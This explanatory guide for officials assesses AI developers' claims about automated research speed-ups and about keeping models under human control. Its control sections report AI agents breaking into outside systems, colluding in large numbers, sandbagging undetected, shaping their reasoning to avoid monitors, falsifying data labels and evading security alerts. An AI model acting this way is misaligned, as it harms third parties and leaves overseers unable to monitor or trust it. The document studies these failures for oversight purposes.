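A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or automatic scoring. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later. This improvement is relevant because reproducing other people's results is part of research. But once every new model scores near the top, the benchmark can't distinguish a slightly better research assistant from a much better one.

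By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its models had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. METR noted in its review that the company's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. When a developer reports that a model has "saturated" a test, officials should ask what evidence the developer used instead.

Another kind of test measures how much a model can speed up a fixed piece of code. With every release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites the code and times it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

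The 52-fold speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so it does not show that Anthropic trains models 52 times faster. If 98% of a program's running time is waste, removing the waste makes it 50 times faster. If engineers have already tuned the program so that only 10% is waste, removing all of it makes the program only about 1.1 times faster. Anthropic warns of this in a footnote and advises readers to compare models with each other, and with the human figure, on the same task. On that comparison, the improvement over one year is large.

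Both kinds of test give the model a goal. To see whether Claude can choose what to do next, Anthropic looked through real research sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

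In all 129 moments, Anthropic already knew that the human had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, but "AI beats researchers 64% of the time" would be a seriously misleading summary.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open-ended project: find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. The score was how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor achieved unaided and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring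 rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. An official might reasonably take this as strong evidence that AI can search for a solution when there is a clear score to improve, though much of research consists of deciding what the score should be.

### Code written by AI

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which is also correct but has a larger denominator that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably somewhat low because Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of what Claude writes.

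The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast the research went. An engineer who used to write a function in an hour might now spend 50 minutes describing it to Claude and checking the result. Claude would have written 100% of the function but saved only ten minutes.

Output per person is a slightly better measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. One reason is that people decide to build different things when code takes less effort to write. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but probably nobody would have spent that long on it. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found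 that 27% of the work people did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Such work has some value, but counting it as time saved exaggerates the speed-up.

Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and that it now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged. If a developer relieves such a bottleneck by reducing human oversight, an increase in code could be a sign of both faster research and weaker control.

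### Staff surveys and the METR trial

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The question is better than most because it is meant to exclude work that people did only because AI made it easy. But respondents had to imagine doing their current job without tools they had used every day for a year or more, and Anthropic itself expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

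The 16-person survey behind the February risk report was weaker. METR (2026) concluded in May that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the coarseness of the questions. METR did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. (It agreed about the risk from the July models, so this was an objection to the argument more than a prediction of disaster.)

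By October 2026, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model were claiming gains of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls. This was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a whole company. In October, METR estimated the company's overall acceleration at about twofold.

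METR's own 2025 trial gave it reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in familiar open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

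That result came from tools that are now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with later ones and reported new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and the experiment was therefore losing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

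The 2025 trial shows that skilled programmers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and can even be wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. It is not evidence that AI slows programmers down today, because the tools have improved since then. But people have not necessarily become better at judging those tools.

Better surveys might help. METR (2026) asked people in three ways how much more value they produced because they had AI tools. It also asked how they divided their working time among activities and how much they used AI in each. A developer's own survey should include these last two questions, since a claim about overall speed depends heavily on the answers.

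### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see how far AI is building the next version of itself. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", a person only supervises. At AL5, according to Mint, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

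林 (2026), in *Anthropic公開AI發展測量工具 揭自動化、算力與代理監管*, a Taiwanese news report, describes how Anthropic arrives at the figure:

1. A Claude research agent goes through employees' work records and lists the tasks they contain.
2. A second Claude agent rates how automated each task is, using Epoch AI's criteria.
3. Anthropic works out what share of the work falls at each level. In August 2026, 26% was at AL4, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.
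4. To check the ratings, Anthropic compares them with ratings by people. The two agree 59% of the time.

林 takes the 59% as a sign of some reliability, but it may be weaker evidence than that. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then at least 64% is at AL3. A rater who put every task at AL3 without reading it would match the published distribution at least 64% of the time. This comparison is only fair if the 59% refers to exact matches and the people rated a typical sample of August's work. If they rated a more varied sample, 59% would be a better result. An official should ask for the full table of agreements and disagreements, especially between AL3 and AL4, because moving tasks across that boundary changes the headline figure.

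Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude might overrate or underrate its own contribution. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the 26% figure itself. But if Anthropic used a newer Claude to rate August's work than February's, some of the rise from under 1% to 26% could come from the change in model.

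The records may also be biased. An AI agent leaves a written trace of nearly everything it does, while a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about why an experiment failed may leave one Slack message or none. A list of tasks compiled from these records would then overrepresent the agent's work.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's index data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first 26%. Staff probably delegated the easiest tasks first, but models are improving quickly enough that the trend might hold anyway.

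On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention.

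OpenAI counts a task as successful even when someone had to step in. Anthropic uses a stricter rule for programming sessions with Claude, counting a session as successful only if another Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By that rule, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. The two companies' success rates measure different things, so an official can't compare them directly.

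It's also unclear how an "intern" relates to OpenAI's High level, which refers to a mid-career engineer. A system that completes several days' worth of well-defined work sounds fairly close to that, at least if it needs no help. OpenAI should be able to say which parts of the definition its intern meets.

### From shares of work to speed

Suppose an official knows how much of the research AI does. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

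speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The rest of the process, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

If the work behind Anthropic's 26% figure used to fill 26% of the time and Claude now does it instantly, only the other 74% still takes time. The speed-up is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, so a project that took a year would take about nine months. Using the 80% figure for code as the share of work affected, and the fourfold gain from the staff survey as the speed-up on that share, gives 1/(0.2 + 0.2), or 2.5. Both calculations use Anthropic's figures, but the first result is below a twofold threshold and the second is above it.

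Neither is a real estimate, because the shares that developers publish aren't shares of time. The 80% is a share of lines of code, and engineers never spent 80% of their time typing. The 26% is a share of the work after AI has changed it, but p has to be a share of the work before that change.

The last point can make a big difference even when a company measures time carefully. Say a project used to take 100 hours, 80 of them on programming, and AI makes programming four times faster. Programming now takes 20 hours and the whole project takes 40, so the speed-up is 2.5. A company that surveyed its staff today would find that programming takes half their time, and if it put 0.5 into the formula instead of 0.8, it would calculate a speed-up of 1.6.

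The limit of 1.35 is also too low because it leaves out the work that AI helps with but doesn't lead. If the 26% became ten times faster, another 65% became one and a half times faster, and the last 9% stayed the same, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8, assuming these are shares of the original time. The company could therefore move at nearly twice its old pace with Claude leading only about a quarter of the work.

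Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, and a commenter on his post discuss what the eightfold increase in code reported by Anthropic might mean. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on things other than code, every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, and nobody writes code they don't need. Then even instant programming could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. The reported increase is larger, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps researchers now try ten ideas in code where they would once have thought harder and tried two. Code output could then rise a great deal while the number of good ideas rose only a little. Kwa stresses that the modelling assumptions are his own, that others at METR disagree with them, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

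Waiting for computing, rather than human work, can be the slow part of research. An AI experiment often means training a model on thousands of chips, and a faster researcher still has to wait for other teams to finish with the machines and then for the run to end. If a project spends 40% of its calendar time waiting for computing and 60% on staff work, making the staff four times as fast makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. Making them twelve times as fast raises that to only about 2.2. However much AI speeds up the staff's work, the project can't become more than 2.5 times as fast.

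Anthropic describes something like this when it reports far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. But the 40% could change. AI can reduce the computing power that experiments need by writing more efficient code, as in the test that produced the 52-fold result, and it may help researchers choose which experiments to run. Computing power does limit research, but nobody outside a company can tell from published figures by how much.

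### Has the pace doubled?

One way to avoid these difficulties is to measure how quickly the models improve, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast the index rises in different periods. By this measure, progress has accelerated twofold if the index is rising twice as fast as before.

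According to thezvi, Anthropic found no sustained doubling when it released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and estimated a research speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. In November, METR reported 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The rise across these three estimates doesn't show that research accelerated that much in a few weeks. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

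The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on public data. With only the released models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because those models could help competitors. Public data would then become even less useful.

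Besides the index, METR's 11-week assessment drew on internal benchmark scores, data on training efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

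METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025, the period used for comparison, may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. It also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. But the current figure could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

A company can also speed up for reasons other than AI, such as buying more chips, hiring more people or having a good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for about 70 percentage points of that, so AI alone would have produced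 a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. With the top of METR's range, 3, the same calculation gives 2.6, well above a doubling.

Whether Anthropic had met a twofold threshold by October was therefore a close call on METR's evidence. The company's decision to count expected progress makes sense in that situation, because an early-warning threshold is of little use if the developer waits several months for data to confirm it while research continues. But a finding based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check, because the forecast depends on information about future models that only the developer has.

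METR saw no significant bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Questions for the developer

An official with time for only one request should ask how the company's capabilities index has changed over time, with unreleased models included, because that comes closest to measuring what the thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are about. The other kinds of evidence help explain the change. These questions apply to most claims about automated research:

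- Which edition of the framework does the finding use, and does the threshold apply to one model or to the company's research as a whole?
- If research is faster, which years is the company comparing it with, and what would the answer be with an earlier starting point?
- What is the newest internal model in the data, and when did its training finish?
- Is a published share a share of tasks, lines of code or hours? How did researchers divide their time before they had these tools?
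- If an AI model did the rating, did the same model rate the earlier period too? Can an outside expert rate a sample of the same tasks?
- What exactly did a survey ask, how many people received it and how many answered?
- How often did a person have to step in during tasks that the company counts as successes?
- How much of the acceleration does the company attribute to AI, and how did it rule out new staff, more computing and better ideas?
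- How long do experiments wait for computing, and has the wait grown as AI has taken on more of the work?
- What result would have led the company to the opposite finding, and did it write that down before it saw the data?

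## Judging a claim that a model stays under human control

A developer argues from indirect evidence that it is unlikely to lose control of a model, and an official has to judge that argument. The developer can't measure the chance of losing control the way it can roughly measure how fast its research is moving, because nobody has yet lost control of a model on a catastrophic scale.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence by the three things a model needs to cause serious harm on its own initiative: means (the skill to do the damage and hide it), motive (an inclination to do it) and opportunity (access, and gaps in supervision). If a developer could prove that any one of these was missing, it wouldn't need evidence on the other two. In practice no developer can prove this, so Delaney and colleagues ask for evidence on all three in case one part of the argument fails.

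### Means, motive and opportunity

Evidence about whether a model has the means to escape human control comes mostly from capability evaluations. The relevant skills include hacking, persuading people, working alone on long tasks, and carrying out a hidden task while appearing to do the assigned one. In 2025, a lack of these skills could sometimes be enough to settle the question, as when METR considered sabotage tests unnecessary for GPT-5.

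The argument that a model lacks the skill to escape human control gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could hardly claim that such a model lacks the skill to break out of a computer network. New tools or further training can also give a model abilities it lacked when the developer tested it.

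Most evidence about a model's motives comes from its behaviour. Testers set up "honeypots", situations in which the model seems able to break the rules unobserved, and count how often it does. Developers also look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and search its internal activity for patterns associated with deception. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. These cases show that leading models sometimes act this way in staged, high-stakes situations, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

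Evidence about opportunity concerns the safeguards around the model: what it can access, how much of its activity the developer monitors, and whether the monitoring works when someone tries to defeat it. Delaney and colleagues consider this evidence strongest when the developer keeps testing its safeguards. But a test may cover less than it seems to. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and corrected it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

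A safeguard may also be off where people assume it is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. These filters guard against misuse by people, but a monitor for misbehaving agents could easily have the same gap.

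Delaney and colleagues expect the case for safety to depend mainly on motive in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity to cause harm. Motive is probably the hardest of the three to test, because a model with harmful aims has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test.

For the same reason, the three parts of the argument can fail together. As an invented example, suppose a developer sees a 10% chance each that its model has a harmful motive, that it has the means, and that the safeguards would miss what it did. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. But a model with a harmful motive might also hide its abilities in tests and act only where it expects no monitoring. If the other two chances are 50% each when the model has a harmful motive, the result is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. So it is worth asking a developer whether its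 evidence about means and opportunity would still hold if it were wrong about motive.

### How Anthropic arrives at "very low"

Anthropic began writing risk reports as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety framework. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, "but not fully negligible", risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

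Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 reaches nearly the same conclusion about a newer model. It considers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, excluding cases where people's deliberate misuse plays a central role, and argues that this risk is "very low but not negligible".

In its general risk report from the same month, Anthropic sets out the argument as a series of claims. It begins with what to expect before examining the model, based on the company's experience with earlier models, the behaviour that its training rewards, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model even when researchers try to make one for study. Anthropic then claims that the model itself has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that its misalignment is limited and depends on context. These two claims concern motive. The Opus 4.6 report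 also adds details relevant to opportunity, including how Anthropic monitors Claude Code, its programming tool, and how it protects the model's weights.

The rating is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and no formula converts test scores into "very low". METR (2026), which reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer has no such record for a model that its staff have only just started using.

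Anthropic's rating barely changed for most of a year. In April 2026 the company considered Mythos Preview riskier than its earlier models but still called the risk very low, and it used the same words for Opus 5 in July. In its August risk report, it raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The change from "very low" in July to "remains low" in September therefore reflects a higher risk estimate, not just different wording.

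A scale like this leaves out a lot of detail. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although it thought the risk had grown between them. An official would learn more from even a rough range of probabilities. If the developer doesn't give one, it could say in advance what would raise the rating by a step.

The August report also contains admissions that weaken its argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists several, including AI agents that ran without monitoring and training that put pressure on how models write out their reasoning. thezvi credits the company for disclosing things it didn't have to, and had expected the mistakes to be at least this bad. The credit seems fair, because a developer that lists its failures is more believable than one that reports none, but the official still has to count those failures against the case for safety.

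### OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses the same question but mainly compares Astra with the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from the same day, describes Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor.

Most of the evidence for better alignment comes from tests of whether the model respects restrictions:

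| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% of runs | None |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a honeypot while stuck on very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | None |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | None |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |

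This looks like a substantial improvement. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them. It designed the honeypot after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and it states that it didn't train Astra on honeypots like this one. Still, Astra's predecessor attacked the honeypot more than half the time, so doing better than it is a low bar.

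The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a more worrying result when it tested Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

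AISI published more results on September 28. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The "better aligned" model therefore did considerably worse on this test. Part of the difference may come from skill, since a weaker model that attempts an attack may fail to finish it. If so, the improvement in alignment was still too small to offset the increase in skill.

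To limit Astra's opportunity to escape human control, OpenAI encrypts the model's weights, restricts who can use them, and monitors all internal activity in which the model can use tools. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. But in sabotage tests on a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team.

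OpenAI concludes that its main protection is the model's underlying alignment and that nothing can substitute for it. Its case therefore already depends mostly on the model's motives, as Delaney and colleagues predicted.

That case is partly circular. OpenAI considers it acceptable that Astra is harder to monitor, because Astra did well on alignment tests. But in the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI judged whether behaviour was misaligned by reading the model's reasoning, and it also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal incriminating information. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better conduct. Probably not all of it does, because acts such as bypassing access controls are usually visible in what the model does as well as in what it writes.

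### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of it in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original work sessions. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra wasn't behaving well only because it recognized the test, but the comparison excludes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

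Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness, which Astra expressed in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning-effort setting. One setting lower, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

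Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. The results are less alarming if Astra attacks outside targets only when it knows they are fake, but AISI doesn't yet know whether that is the case. A model's belief that its environment is simulated is also not much of a safeguard, because the belief can be wrong. AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their instructions.

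### Sandbagging and hidden reasoning

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, undermines the evidence on means. To see whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to avoid detection as well, and had a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

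These experiments test Astra's ability to fail deliberately, because it was instructed to fail. It is harder to say whether Astra ever does so unprompted. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra sandbags on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. However, AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its unprompted tests.

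The problem extends to claims about self-improvement. OpenAI judged that Astra doesn't reach OpenAI's High level for AI research, partly because it scored 78% on finding and fixing 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, below the indicative threshold. A finding like that now needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

Monitors depend heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. That reasoning is less useful to them if the model can control what it writes. OpenAI tested this by asking models to obey arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In AISI's own version of the test, Sol succeeded 48% of the time and Astra 93%.

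A model can also hide its reasoning by not writing it down. AISI estimated how hard a maths problem each model could solve without written reasoning, measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so a misdeed that takes a lot of planning should leave traces. This is one of the last useful arguments that a model lacks the means to evade human control, and it may not hold for the next model.

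Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic mistakenly trained models this way at least twice, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning in general.

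OpenAI expects that if the trend continues in future models, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. It has also promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It would help regulators to have that limit in writing before a model reaches it.

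### What a run of clean tests can prove

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Say a developer runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of a completely clean result is

(1 − p)^300

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0099. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 1% per trial. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

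A bound of 1% still allows many failures at the scale on which developers use their models. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform in August. If each did one run, a 1% failure rate would mean about 300 failures, and the clean test doesn't rule that out. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 30,000 runs, a developer would need about 90,000 trials without a failure.

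For example, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. A tester who stopped at 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Yet at that rate, 30,000 runs would contain about 51 falsifications.

The calculation assumes that the model faces the same mix of tasks in testing and in use, with the same tools and safeguards and the same belief about whether anyone is watching. Without that assumption, 300 clean trials put no bound on failures in use. Small differences between testing and use can matter. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, so a developer that tested only with those prompts would have reported none.

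The trials also have to be independent. If the developer ran ten scenarios thirty times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the 300 runs count as only ten trials and the upper bound is about 26%. The scorer also has to detect failures. If it misses half of them, a 1% upper bound on the detected failure rate implies a 2% upper bound on the actual rate.

Even a correct average failure rate is little help in predicting how many agents will fail at once. If 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about 12 will fail per day on average. But if the agents influence each other, there could be no failures on most days and hundreds on a single day.

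### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

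Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its employees' coding sessions and many of its training runs for misaligned model behaviour, and had graded such behaviour by severity in earlier system cards. Those assessments provided little evidence about what a large group of agents might do together in a hacking test without the usual safeguards. OpenAI did not extend its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including during tests, until after the incident.

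Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore took a week from the end of the attack to trace it to its own systems, and a little over six weeks to publish a full report.

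In a later post about its preparations for Astra, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This may well be true, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran those tests. It would also mean that customers' agents had protections that the company's own test agents lacked, so an assessment of the product would have missed the problem.

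In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that its monitor has only ever assigned the highest severity level, reserved for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, by mistake or in artificial tests. Either the monitor didn't cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, or an attack by about 700 of them didn't qualify for the highest level. OpenAI should explain which, because in the second case the absence of top-level flags for Astra is much less reassuring.

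Anthropic's incidents involved fewer agents but took longer to become public. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards.

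During this period Anthropic was still describing its models' alignment risk as very low. It announced the breaches itself, at least three months after the earliest test. An official would want to know how much of that time passed before anyone at the company noticed. A developer that takes three months to detect a breach has poor monitoring. If it detects the breach at once, the problem is late disclosure, which the legal deadlines for reporting incidents may or may not cover.

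On August 4, AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty barrier can't explain what it did.

These incidents don't prove that Anthropic's "very low" rating was wrong, because the rating was about contributing to a catastrophe and none of them was one. It is fairer to judge the rating by whether the claims supporting it held up. The claims about opportunity held up poorly, because at both companies agents reached real systems from a test that was supposed to be contained. The claims about motive also look weaker, although METR's finding about the scorer suggests that the OpenAI agents were pursuing a test result rather than any larger plan. Anthropic raised its rating in August, which suggests that it drew a similar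 conclusion.

Both companies had used dangerous-capability tests mainly to gather evidence about risk, but in these cases the risk was also greatest during the tests. Testers remove the safeguards to see what a model can do, give it a hard target and let it run for a long time. A report on internal use should therefore cover testing as well as everyday work by staff.

### Signs of a weak claim

An official can spot most of these signs without running a test. Any one of them is a good reason to ask for more evidence before relying on the developer's conclusion.

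- The argument depends on something the model can't do, and the developer hasn't tested that again since it gave the model new tools or more training.
- The developer compares the model only with its predecessor, and the predecessor behaved badly.
- The tests of motive come with no figure for evaluation awareness, or with a high one that the developer doesn't take into account.
- A monitor scored the tests by reading the model's reasoning, and the developer reports elsewhere that this reasoning has become less revealing.
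- "No failures observed" appears without the number of runs, the number of different scenarios or the share of failures that the scorer would catch.
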